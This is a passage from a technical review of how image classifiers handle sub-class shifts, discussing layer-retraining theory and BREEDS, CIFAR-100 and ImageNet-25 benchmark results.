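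An exact repair of this kind changes every convolutional layer. An approximate repair may change less of the network. Cohen and Welling cite evidence that AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, learned features that respond to rotation in a regular way, which a later layer might exploit. Ji and colleagues list rotation among the input-level shifts that layers near the input can usually handle, but the mathematics gives little support for that. Measured by the number of weights changed, a global rotation could easily need a larger repair than a swap of sub-classes.

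The argument therefore works best for shifts that act on each pixel separately, such as tints and brightness changes. Blur is an intermediate case because, even if it has an inverse, undoing it usually takes a wide filter, which a first layer with small filters can only approximate.

### Whether a map from bicycles to buses exists

The premise that no map turns the old sub-classes into the new ones also needs a qualification. In *Optimal Transport for Domain Adaptation*, Courty, Flamary and colleagues (2015) treat the whole difference between source and target as one unknown, possibly nonlinear transformation of the inputs that preserves the labels. This transformation could even be the contrived map from bicycles to buses that the definition of a global shift had to exclude. Courty and colleagues call searching all possible transformations intractable, so they choose the one that moves the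 source images onto the target images with the smallest total squared distance between where each image starts and ends.

So the premise should say that a swap has no map simple enough for one early layer to absorb. Even this version is false for the toy network. Its repaired first layer gives the train the features (2, 0), which belonged to the bicycle, and gives the hamster the features (0, 2), which belonged to the mouse. One layer has in effect absorbed a map between the old and new sub-classes, which is easy with two pictures on each side. Real buses appear at many angles, sizes and distances, and what distinguishes them from wardrobes extends over much more of the picture than a 5-by-5 filter covers. Very plausibly, no first-layer adjustment could give buses bicycle-like features for the rest of the network to use, but this is a judgement about photographs that neither proposition proves.

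No single map can undo conditional rotation either, because a layer would already need the label to reverse the rotation correctly. Ji and colleagues also point out that the black corners in the rotated images lean in opposite directions for the two groups, which makes the label classes easier to tell apart. A network could learn to infer part of the label from the corners without getting better at recognising tilted objects. Results on conditional rotation may partly reflect this shortcut, which is another reason not to apply them to swaps.

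### What an output layer can do with old features

The most secure premise is that an output layer cannot create features. Any calculation that starts from $h$ must give the same answer for two pictures with the same $h$. Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, use this fact to prove a stronger result. If a network has random weights and its first layer stays frozen, then with probability one, retraining cannot make it match a one-layer target network, even if every later layer is free to change. This is because the frozen layer gives the same output for some inputs that the target network maps to different outputs.

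They also prove that small, low-rank changes to all the layers can succeed in the same situation. In a low-rank change, the table of adjustments to a layer is the product of two much smaller tables. For a network with 10 layers and 100 numbers per layer, retraining the last nine layers adjusts 90,000 weights and fails. Low-rank changes to all ten layers need about 20,000 adjustable numbers, plus the constants, and can match the target exactly. The toy repair for trains and hamsters is a change of the lowest possible rank, since it alters only the column of weights for $x_3$.

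Zeng and Lee prove only that suitable changes exist, and training on a small sample may not find them. A change can also involve too few weights to help. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) reports that, in networks that simulate physical systems, retraining only the output layer and the layers that rescale features (0.05% of the weights) did no better than starting from scratch. Adding modules amounting to 5% of the weights recovered most of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

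Merging inputs can also make the output layer wrong even when the correct label of every picture stays the same. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) show in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that $P(Y \mid h)$, the distribution of labels given the features $h$, can change between source and target even if $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. Only an invertible feature map guarantees that the rule from features to labels carries over. Suppose that a network computes the same features for buses as for wardrobes. In a source without buses, every picture with those features shows furniture. In a target with as many buses as wardrobes, only half of them do, so the best output layer gets 50% of these pictures right.

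All of this matters only if the source-trained model lacks the features it needs. This is the argument's weakest premise. We need experiments to find out whether real networks lack those features, but we can use theory to predict when they are likely to.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a two-layer network without the ReLU. Each training step moves the first-layer weights only along directions that the training inputs contain. If $x_3$ is zero in every source picture, as in the toy example, the weights on $x_3$ keep their starting values. In the toy network, those values were zero. A real network usually starts from random weights, which could be useful by chance.

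For example, suppose the leftover weights on $x_3$ are 0.1 in the first feature and 0.3 in the second. The train has the features (0.2, 0.6) and scores −0.4, so the network classifies it as a mammal. The hamster still has the features (0, 0). The two pictures now have different features, and an output layer that computes $h_1 - 0.1$ classifies both correctly, along with the original bicycle and mouse. No layer below the output has to change, although the network learned nothing about $x_3$ in training.

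Such leftovers do not always survive. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, study networks of several linear layers that start from weights close to zero. They show that training on the source strips the features down to the one direction that the source task uses. They then let the target task use a direction at an angle $\theta$ to it and retrain the output layer on $n$ target examples. With both directions scaled to length one, the expected error is

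$$\sin^2\theta + \frac{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\theta}{n - 2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the labels. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first untouched. At an angle of 30 degrees the error never falls below 0.25, and at 60 degrees it never falls below 0.75. At 90 degrees the floor is 1, which is the error of a model that always predicts zero.

Full fine-tuning has no such floor, but it needs data. At 60 degrees and without label noise, its expected error is $1 - n/d$, where $n$ is the number of target examples, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $n$ is at most $d$. Only when $n$ exceeds $d/4$ is this error lower than that of output-layer retraining, which leaves the imperfect features unchanged.

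Tahir and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations of two-layer ReLU networks. They generate the target labels with a network of 100 hidden units and the source labels with a copy of that network with some units deleted. The more units they delete, the more features the target requires that the source did not, and the higher the minimum error after retraining the output layer. They also find that training that discards fewer features can prevent a source-trained model from doing worse than one trained from scratch.

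In their model, the inputs come from the same distribution in source and target but the correct outputs change, whereas when trains replace bicycles in a swap of sub-classes, the inputs change and the correct outputs stay the same. In both cases the error has a floor because the frozen features miss something the target depends on, but the angle $\theta$ has no obvious counterpart in a set of photographs.

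### A theorem about new directions

Theorem 1 in Lee and colleagues' paper comes closer to the case of an introduced sub-class. It uses Kumar and colleagues' linear network, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, and the same rule gives the correct output for every source and target input. The source inputs fill a space of $d_{\text{src}}$ dimensions. Half of the target inputs come from the source distribution, and the other half fill $d_{\text{orth}}$ new dimensions at right angles to the source space. The old half corresponds to bicycles and motorcycles, and the new half to a kind of vehicle that has nothing in common with them.

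The theorem compares first-layer tuning, which leaves $v$ frozen, with full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues show that a source, a target and a sample size exist for which first-layer tuning reaches zero loss on the whole target distribution, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, while full fine-tuning has a positive loss at every moment of training. Their proof takes a network with a single feature and a number of target examples $n$ that satisfies

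$$d_{\text{src}} > n > 10\, d_{\text{orth}} \log(2/\delta)$$

The target sample must be large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover the source directions. With 5 new directions and a 95% probability of success, this requires at least 185 target examples and more source directions than target examples.

An example with three directions shows why the two methods differ. Let the correct output be $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, where the source contains only the first two directions and the third is new. The network computes $v(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_3)$. After source training it has $v = 1$, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and a leftover starting value of $b_3 = 0.1$. The target sample consists of one example along $x_1$ and one along $x_3$, so it contains nothing along $x_2$. The correct output for one unit in any direction is 1, and the networks give the following:

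| Layers retrained | Along $x_1$ (old, in the sample) | Along $x_2$ (old, not in the sample) | Along $x_3$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Output layer only | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| First layer only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1.19 | 1 |

Retraining the output layer changes only $v$, which scales all three directions together, so it cannot correct the new direction without introducing errors in the old ones. Tuning the first layer instead raises $b_3$ to 1. The sample has no component along $x_2$, so $b_2$ does not change, and because $v$ is frozen, the network's output in that direction stays correct.

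Full fine-tuning fits both sampled directions but gets the missing one, $x_2$, wrong. When training takes very small steps, $v^2 - (b_1^2 + b_2^2 + b_3^2)$ stays constant. Fitting the new direction raises $v$ to about 1.19. Training lowers $b_1$ to compensate, but no example causes it to lower $b_2$, so the output along $x_2$ is 19% too high.

Lee and colleagues' proof is similar. With fewer examples than source directions, some source direction is missing from the sample, and any change to $v$ makes the output wrong there. So $v$ must stay the same, and the constant quantity then fixes the total length of $b$. The source part of $b$ must also stay the same, so the part in the new directions must keep the length it had at random initialisation. Fitting the new directions requires one particular length, and a random starting value has zero probability of matching it exactly, so full fine-tuning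 cannot reach zero loss.

First-layer tuning avoids this conflict. With $v$ frozen, the problem becomes ordinary least squares, and training fits every example in the sample. With high probability, the new examples in the sample span all the new directions, so a linear model that fits them is correct everywhere in that space. In old directions that the sample doesn't cover, training leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

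This result favours the location claim over the size claim. The network needs a change below the output, and the best change alters only one layer. Retraining more than that does harm when data is scarce. Kumar and colleagues prove a related result for features that already suit both old and new data. In that case, full fine-tuning can distort the features, and retraining only the output layer does better on inputs that the fine-tuning data does not cover.

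However, the theorem proves only that the loss after full fine-tuning is above zero, so the loss could still be very small. The proof uses one feature, while even the smallest practical networks have dozens. It also assumes that the old sub-classes remain in the target. If trains and hamsters replaced everything else, forgetting bicycles would not raise the loss, and full fine-tuning should also reach zero loss given enough examples. The theorem therefore models the introduction of new sub-classes alongside old ones, but it is a poor guide to complete replacement, which is the harder case for the output layer.

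A two-layer network also has no middle. Its first layer is both nearest the input and directly before the output layer, so a theorem that favours tuning it does not show whether a change should come early or late in a deeper network. Adding linear layers would not help, because a stack of them still computes a single linear map, as Tahir and colleagues acknowledge about their own model. Lee and colleagues expect feature-level shifts to call for changes in the middle of a network, but they base this on their causal heuristic and on experiments in which they retrain one block of a deep network at a time.

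## Benchmarks built from label hierarchies

Only experiments on real photographs can show whether source-trained networks lack the features they need for new sub-classes. If researchers collected new target photographs, the cameras, photographers and selection rules would probably change along with the sub-classes. They therefore take both the source and the target from one existing dataset with coarse and fine labels.

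Researchers use a dataset's coarse labels as the label classes and divide the fine labels within each class between source and target. They train the network on the source pictures with only the coarse labels, then test its coarse predictions on the target pictures. They don't edit any of the pictures. Santurkar and colleagues turned this into a general recipe, BREEDS, for any dataset whose labels fall into sensible groups. It picks sub-classes at random and assigns half to the source and half to the target.

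### CIFAR-100 and its groups

Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton created CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine labels with 500 training and 100 test images each. Krizhevsky grouped these labels into 20 label classes of five, so each label class has 2,500 training images. With three of the five sub-classes in the source and two in the target, the source has 1,500 training images per label class and the target has 1,000.

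Some CIFAR-100 groups contain things that look alike, such as the maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows in the "trees" class. The members of other groups are related more by meaning than by appearance. The bicycles, motorcycles, pick-up trucks, buses and trains of the earlier examples belong to "vehicles 1", while "vehicles 2" contains lawn-mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors. A rocket has almost no visible part in common with a lawn-mower, and a streetcar looks much more like a bus or a train than like a rocket or a lawn-mower.

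Suppose the source has only lawn-mowers and rockets under "vehicles 2", and buses and trains under "vehicles 1". A person who had seen only those pictures would put a streetcar with the buses. A network that does the same makes a sensible guess, which counts as an error only because Krizhevsky put streetcars under "vehicles 2". Some of the accuracy that a model loses after a swap on CIFAR-100 comes from conventions that nobody could infer from the source, so a low score on new sub-classes is weak evidence that the features are poor.

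Krizhevsky admits on the dataset's web page that mushrooms "aren't really fruit or vegetables" and that bears "aren't really carnivores", although the dataset groups them that way.

### Three ways to divide CIFAR-100

The mildest design keeps every sub-class in the source but makes some of them rare. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) took 40% of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, then removed 75% of one sub-class in each label class. That leaves the rare sub-class with about 50 of the 850 pictures in its label class, or 6%, compared with 20% in the test set. Importance weights of about 3.4 for the rare sub-class and 0.85 for the others would correct for this reweighting.

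They aimed to find a model's weak spots automatically. For each label class, they trained a linear classifier to separate the pictures the model got right from those it got wrong. The classifier used features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, so it could also match the errors to a caption. In 80% of the label classes, the caption that best matched the errors named the rare sub-class.

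However, as the rare sub-class in each label class, Jain and colleagues chose the one on which an earlier model, trained on the full training set, had done worst, so some of the difficulty was there before they removed any pictures. The errors did form a clearer pattern as they removed more of the sub-class, so scarcity mattered too.

The paper's list of worst sub-classes includes both mushrooms and bears. It also includes buses under "vehicles 1" and streetcars under "vehicles 2", perhaps because the model often confused the two. The paper does not report which labels the model gave them instead, so this is only a guess, but it fits the idea that awkward grouping causes some of the errors.

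In a stricter design, the source and target share no sub-classes. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) trains on the first three sub-classes of each label class and tests on the last two. The sub-classes are listed alphabetically, so for "vehicles 1" the source contains bicycles, buses and motorcycles, and the target contains pick-up trucks and trains.

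They take one label class at a time as normal and measure how reliably a method based on a network's features ranks pictures from other classes as more unusual. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. One version of CLIP scores 88.5 when training and testing use the same sub-classes and 73.7 when the test sub-classes are new. The new sub-classes clearly make the task harder, but this 15-point drop is not comparable with a 15-point drop in classification accuracy.

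*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) also divides the sub-classes three to two, and it does report accuracy. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, correctly classified 84.7% of new pictures from the source sub-classes but only 44.8% of those from the target sub-classes. With 20 label classes, random guessing would get 5% right. In Fang and colleagues' version, described earlier, part of the test is familiar from training.

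The harshest design, from studies of networks that learn a series of tasks, gives each label class only one sub-class per task. If lawn-mowers are the only "vehicles 2" in the source data, the pictures don't show which of their properties are characteristic of the label class and which are specific to lawn-mowers.

In an experiment on ImageNet photographs with 25 label classes, Su and colleagues varied the number of source sub-classes per label class from one to four while keeping the number of training pictures the same.

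| Source sub-classes per label class | Accuracy on source sub-classes (%) | Accuracy on unseen sub-classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.8 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 35.9 |
| 3 | 85.6 | 44.4 |
| 4 | 85.8 | 45.8 |

Training on three source sub-classes instead of one raised accuracy on unseen sub-classes by 18 points without any extra pictures. Two studies of "sub-population shift" on the same photographs can therefore report very different drops in accuracy if they use different numbers of source sub-classes. This number probably also affects how much of the network has to change afterwards, although the experiment included no retraining on the target.

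### Why BREEDS needed a new hierarchy

Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. ImageNet's classes already have places in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so it might seem enough to cut that hierarchy at some level and use the resulting groups as label classes. They found three problems with this:

- Some groups are abstract. Umbrellas and roofs are both "coverings" in WordNet, but they look nothing alike.
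- The level of detail is uneven. The part of the hierarchy under "dog" is 25 times as large as the part under "cat", so two groups at the same depth can differ greatly in breadth.
- A word can belong to several groups. In an earlier automatic grouping based on WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" had 49 ImageNet classes in common, so many pictures had two correct labels.

They therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract groups, moved others up or down until groups at the same depth were about equally specific, and dropped ImageNet classes that fitted nowhere. In the result, every class has exactly one parent. They then chose a depth, took the groups at that depth as label classes, and drew the same number of sub-classes at random for each. This produced four tasks:

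| Task | Label classes | Sub-classes per label class (source + target) | Example label class | Source examples | Target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 13 | 10 + 10 | Wheeled vehicle | Unicycle, minibus | Streetcar, tank |
| Entity-30 | 30 | 4 + 4 | Primate | Baboon, chimpanzee | Siamang, capuchin |
| Living-17 | 17 | 2 + 2 | Bear | Sloth bear, American black bear | Ice bear, brown bear |
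| Non-living-26 | 26 | 2 + 2 | Ball | Volleyball, punching bag | Ping-pong ball, soccer ball |

All four benchmarks completely replace the sub-populations within each class, and they are much larger than CIFAR-100. Entity-30 has about 159,000 source and 149,000 target training images, according to *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*.

The editing did not remove every oddity. In Entity-30, "footwear" includes knee pads. In Non-living-26, the class "digital computer" has laptops in the source and notebooks in the target, which are nearly the same thing, while "ball" has volleyballs and punching bags in the source and ping-pong balls and soccer balls in the target. So although all the target sub-classes are labeled as distinct from the source ones, some differ much more than others from what the network saw in training.

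Santurkar and colleagues also tested how much the split between source and target sub-classes affects accuracy. In a favourable split, source and target sub-classes share a parent in the hierarchy, so each target sub-class has close relatives in the source. In an adversarial split, source and target sub-classes are as far apart in the hierarchy as possible. Accuracy on the source was about the same for favourable, random and adversarial splits. Accuracy on the target varied greatly and was lowest for the adversarial split.

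### How people did on the same task

Santurkar and colleagues had paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk check whether the target pictures visibly belonged with the source pictures, because a drop in accuracy would mean little if they did not. Each worker saw 20 source pictures from each of two label classes, without the class names so that they had to judge by appearance, and then sorted 12 new pictures into the two groups. For comparison, other rounds used new pictures of the source sub-classes, or groups taken from the unedited WordNet.

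The workers were only slightly less accurate on target sub-classes than on source ones, and for Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. They did better on the BREEDS groups than on the WordNet groups, which suggests that the manual editing helped. The researchers' best network, DenseNet-121, was more accurate than the workers on source sub-classes but less accurate on target ones when given the same kind of two-way choice.

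The workers' scores show that the task is possible, but comparing them with the network's is unfair. The workers already knew the sub-classes that were new to the network. Even with the word "bear" hidden, an adult can recognise a polar bear and know that it belongs with black bears. The workers also chose between only two classes, which is far easier than choosing among 17 or 30, so their scores do not show how well people would do on the full tasks.

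### How much accuracy unadapted models lose

Santurkar and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch on the source and tested them on the target without any retraining. Accuracy fell by more than 30 points in most cases. The figures for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, are typical:

| Task | Accuracy from guessing (%) | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
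| Entity-13 | 7.7 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 |
| Entity-30 | 3.3 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 |
| Living-17 | 5.9 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 |
| Non-living-26 | 3.8 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 |

The smaller ResNet-18 is within about 1.5 points of these figures on every task. Across all the networks, those with higher source accuracy tended to keep a larger share of it on the target.

These losses are large, but the target scores are still far above chance. Even on Non-living-26, the network gets about 11 times as many pictures right as guessing would. Features learned from trolleybuses and minibuses evidently carry over to some of the school buses. The scores don't show whether the remaining errors come from missing features or from an output layer that puts the wrong weights on useful ones. Retraining only the output layer on target pictures does recover part of the loss.

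The smaller drop on Entity-13 may not be due to its ten source sub-classes per label class. Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing the tasks in this way, because the tasks also differ in the breadth and number of their label classes and in the amount of training data. The experiment with one to four source sub-classes is better evidence that variety helps, since it held the number of pictures fixed.

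They also tried training methods that make networks more resistant to image corruption, such as blanking out random blocks of each picture or training on pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. None of the target accuracies they list rose by more than 1.4 points over ordinary training. Adding random noise to the training pictures cut ResNet-18's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 46.2%, although they think a better-chosen noise level would do less harm. Santurkar and colleagues add in their 2021 published version that the gains are much smaller than those the same kinds of method bring against corruption. A swap of sub-classes therefore seems to be a different problem from a global change in image quality. Like Yang and colleagues' scores on Living-17, this result is about preparing a network before the shift, not repairing it afterwards.

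### Scores in 2025 and 2026

BREEDS is still in use. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses all four tasks to test methods that predict a model's accuracy, with separate tests for familiar and new sub-classes. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses Living-17 and Entity-30 to study learning with 4 to 16 images per class.

Networks trained from scratch have barely improved on these tasks since 2020. Su and colleagues trained five designs on two of them and got these accuracies on the target sub-classes:

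| Network | Year of design | Living-17 (%) | Non-living-26 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 53.8 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 2016 | 61.4 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2016 | 56.8 | 45.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2021 | 42.5 | 30.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 2022 | 57.3 | 42.9 |

ViT-B/16, a transformer like today's language models, came last on both tasks, behind a network from 2012. It was also the least accurate on the source sub-classes, probably because transformers need more than the roughly 40,000 training pictures in the Living-17 source. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points between the other networks may be due to chance.

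Changing the method may help more than changing the architecture. An ordinary classifier learns to tell the label classes apart, while a generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and chooses the label under which a new picture is most probable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) trained generative classifiers from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30. They had higher target accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same source accuracy, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30.

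Large pretrained networks can do well with very little source data. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze a version of CLIP and fitted a linear classifier to its features, using only five source pictures per label class. The classifier reached 65.3% on Entity-13 and 66.9% on Entity-30, both above the ResNet-50 trained on the full source data. Adjusting the features to match human judgements of similarity raised these scores to 71.9% and 70.0%. But CLIP had already trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which very likely included most of the target sub-classes.

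### Newer benchmarks with more sub-classes

Two larger benchmarks in Su and colleagues' study show how much the loss in accuracy depends on what the source covers. The first, iNat-25, consists of wildlife photographs labeled by 25 biological orders. Its sub-classes are species, with 3,427 in the source and as many in the target, so each order has an average of about 137 source species. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 63.6%, a much smaller drop than on BREEDS. With that many source species, a target species is likely to have a close relative among them.

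The second, ImageNet-25, is the collection behind the experiment with one to four source sub-classes. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich devised its split in 2019, before BREEDS. In full, it has 383 source sub-classes and 3,872 target ones, divided very unevenly among the label classes. For ResNet-50, average accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but the average hides enormous differences:

| Label class | Source sub-classes | Accuracy on source sub-classes (%) | Accuracy on unseen sub-classes (%) |
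|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| Wheeled vehicle | 27 | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3 | 49.7 |
| Amphibian | 8 | 92.3 | 82.0 |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3 | 19.3 |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0 | 5.3 |

The network hardly needs to change for dogs and wheeled vehicles, but it is almost always wrong on big cats, perhaps because "cat" is a separate label class. The number of source sub-classes explains much of this variation but not all of it, since the network does far better on amphibians than on vegetables even though amphibians have fewer. A single figure for how much change a swap requires would therefore be misleading, even for one network on one dataset.

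Su and colleagues also compared swaps with global shifts. They corrupted pictures of the source sub-classes, using methods such as blur and noise, until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on new sub-classes. They then compared the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its predicted label. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption but only 9.9 under the swap.

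In the same network, the features of new sub-classes were no further from the typical features of the source classes than those of familiar sub-classes. The researchers infer that training on coarse labels merges the sub-classes of a label class in the network's features. An average distance does not show how often the network merges buses with other vehicles, which would be harmless, rather than with furniture.

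*Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026) holds some classes back as unfamiliar and tests whether a model can find the right level of the label hierarchy for them. It uses two collections of wildlife photographs, one with about 1,500 kinds of bird, and a third built from ImageNet and WordNet. Researchers could use the same collections to swap sub-classes under fixed labels, but the published scores do not measure how models handle such a swap.

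### What the construction cannot control

Taking source and target from one dataset keeps the collection method the same, but sub-classes differ in more than the object itself. In Living-17, the source bears are sloth bears and American black bears, while the target includes polar bears, which are white and often stand on snow or ice. The colours and backgrounds of the "bear" images therefore change too, and some of the loss of accuracy may come from those changes instead of from the animal's shape.

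Most studies also use only one division of the sub-classes. Santurkar and colleagues report margins of error of about 1 to 2.5 points, but these come from resampling and do not cover the effect of drawing different sub-classes. Living-17 has only 34 target sub-classes, so another random draw could easily change accuracy on it by more than those margins, as the favourable and adversarial splits suggest. A gap of two or three points between adaptation methods on one split is therefore weak evidence about swaps in general.

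CIFAR-100's low resolution is a further problem, because retraining cannot recover details that its pictures lack. Su and colleagues treat CIFAR-100 as a quick check and rely mainly on datasets with larger pictures. But training on small pictures takes little compute, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times.

The most serious problem for research on retraining is that the benchmarks overlap with pretraining data. All four BREEDS tasks, including Living-17, take their sub-classes from the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which many image models are first trained. CIFAR-100 has a similar problem, because ImageNet has its own classes for streetcars and school buses.

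This overlap is not a problem in a study of reweighting, where the model is supposed to have been trained on every sub-class. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), for example, uses the BREEDS method to group ImageNet classes and changes only how common each group is. All the models it tests were trained on ImageNet. In a study of replacement, however, such a model may already have the features it is supposed to lack. Retraining the output layer would then work better than it would on truly new sub-classes, which would bias the result against the location claim.

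The overlap can be avoided by training from scratch or by choosing target sub-classes from outside the pretraining data. Santurkar and colleagues and Su and colleagues train from scratch in their main experiments. ImageNet-25 allows the second approach, because its target sub-classes come from the larger ImageNet collection and none of them is among the usual 1,000 classes. When Su and colleagues started from a frozen network pretrained on those 1,000 classes, the gap between familiar and new sub-classes narrowed only from 30.3 to 28.0 points. This result comes from one network on one dataset, but it suggests that pretraining does little to close the gap when the pretraining data doesn't include the target sub-classes. If ImageNet pretraining closed much more of the gap on a BREEDS task, the most likely reason would be the overlap.

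## Whether retraining the output layer is enough

A source-trained network may lose accuracy on new sub-classes because its features are inadequate or only because its output weights are wrong. Retraining the output layer on target images distinguishes the two causes, because it can fix only the output weights.

Santurkar and colleagues ran this test on the four BREEDS tasks. The output layer of each source-trained network trained for 40,000 steps of 128 target pictures each. Living-17 has roughly 44,000 target training pictures, so the layer went through the whole set more than a hundred times. ResNet-50 got these results on new target pictures:

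| Task | Target accuracy before retraining (%) | Target accuracy after retraining the output layer (%) | Source accuracy (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 58 |
| Entity-30 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 89.3 | 69 |
| Living-17 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 92.4 | 81 |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 88.1 | 75 |

Retraining recovers more than half of the lost accuracy on every task, but leaves the network 6 to 12 points below its source accuracy. Source accuracy is a rough guide to what a network can achieve on the target, because the sub-classes were split between source and target at random. The gap alone would still not prove that the features are at fault, since the target sub-classes might be harder to recognise. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also trained every layer of new networks on the target pictures, and these were more accurate on the target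 than the networks with a retrained output layer.

On Living-17, ResNet-50 loses 34.2 points of accuracy when the sub-classes change. Retraining the output layer recovers 27.7 points, and the remaining 6.4 or so seem to be due to the features. On Entity-13 the total loss is smaller, at 29.1 points, but the part due to the features is larger, at 12.2. The claim about where the problem lies therefore holds on all four tasks, but the raw drop in accuracy is much larger than the part that comes from below the output layer.

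### What the remaining errors show about the features

The remaining errors can be attributed to the features only if the output layer had enough examples to find nearly the best weights. It probably did, since Living-17 has about 2,600 target pictures per label class. Santurkar and colleagues also tried 13 learning rates, which set the size of each training step, and kept the one with the best accuracy on the test pictures. Selecting the rate for output-layer retraining this way slightly overstates its accuracy, so the true shortfall may be a little larger.

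The test can only detect features that a weighted sum can use. Suppose a network computes two features, and vehicles have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) while mammals have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum separates the two label classes, but the product of the features does, because it is positive for vehicles and negative for mammals. An engineer could repair this network by inserting a new layer between the features and the output while keeping every existing layer frozen. The BREEDS result therefore shows that retraining the output layer is not enough, though it does not strictly show that one of the old layers has to change.

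The test also measures accuracy only on the new sub-classes, so retraining the output layer can reduce accuracy on the old ones without affecting the result. When new sub-classes join the old ones instead of replacing them, a single row of weights has to work for both. Those weights cannot do better on the new sub-classes than weights chosen for the new sub-classes alone. If the features are the same, the shortfall on the new sub-classes should therefore be at least as large for an introduction as in BREEDS.

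Unadapted networks do worst on the adversarial splits of BREEDS, where the old and new sub-classes are furthest apart. But after Santurkar and colleagues retrained the output layer, target accuracy was about the same on adversarial, random and favourable splits. So the distance between old and new sub-classes seems to affect mainly how wrong the old output weights are. This is evidence against a simple form of the size claim, in which a more drastic swap needs a larger change to the lower layers.

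The design of the network also matters. On Entity-30, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same target accuracy before retraining, 51.7% and 51.2%. After their output layers are retrained on target labels, they reach 75.1% and 77.6%, while the smaller ResNet-18 reaches 73.1%. ResNet-50's output layer receives 2,048 features, four times as many as in the other two, which may partly explain its higher accuracy after retraining. Its advantage over ResNet-34 appears only after retraining, so accuracy before retraining is a poor guide to the quality of the features.

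### Source training that prepares the features

A training method could leave accuracy on new sub-classes unchanged and still produce features that a retrained output layer can use better. Santurkar and colleagues checked this for methods against image corruption, which had barely helped unadapted networks. ResNet-18 got these results on Living-17:

| Training method | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy before retraining (%) | Target accuracy after retraining (%) |
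|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 58.2 | 83.4 |
| Blanking out random blocks | 93.1 | 59.6 | 85.1 |
| Adversarial training | 90.4 | 55.8 | 83.0 |
| Adding random noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 77.3 |
| Restyling the pictures | 79.2 | 44.0 | 72.7 |

Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes chosen to fool the network, did not help ResNet-18 on any of the four tasks. In ResNet-50, the milder of two strengths raised accuracy after retraining by 0.8 to 2.3 points, depending on the task. On Living-17, retraining raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy from 56.0% to 87.2%, compared with 86.0% for the ordinary network after retraining. That difference is smaller than the margin of error of about 1.7 points on each figure.

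Santurkar and colleagues describe the Living-17 result as almost comparable to source accuracy. It is 3.6 points below the source accuracy of the same network and 5.2 points below that of the ordinary one. A small gap also doesn't guarantee good target accuracy, since it can result from low source accuracy, as it does for the networks trained with random noise. After retraining, they are only 2.8 points below their own source accuracy, but about 6 points worse than ordinary networks on the target.

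Restyled pictures keep the shapes of objects but replace their textures, which pushes a network to rely on shape. Networks trained on them were the least accurate on every task after retraining. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that texture may be important for these tasks, especially when the sub-classes change. This is plausible for Living-17, where many old and new members of a label class share fur, feathers or scales. Recognizing a new sub-class may depend on features that a person would not think of as defining the label.

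### What networks trained on coarse labels keep

A network trained only to recognise "bear" has useful features for kinds of bear it has never trained on. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested how much detail survives training on coarse labels. They merged the 1,000 ImageNet labels into 127 coarser ones and trained AlexNet on those from scratch. For each test picture, they found the picture with the most similar features and checked whether the two had the same fine label. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 labels. For example, the coarse network could match one macaque to another, although it had never been trained on a macaque label.

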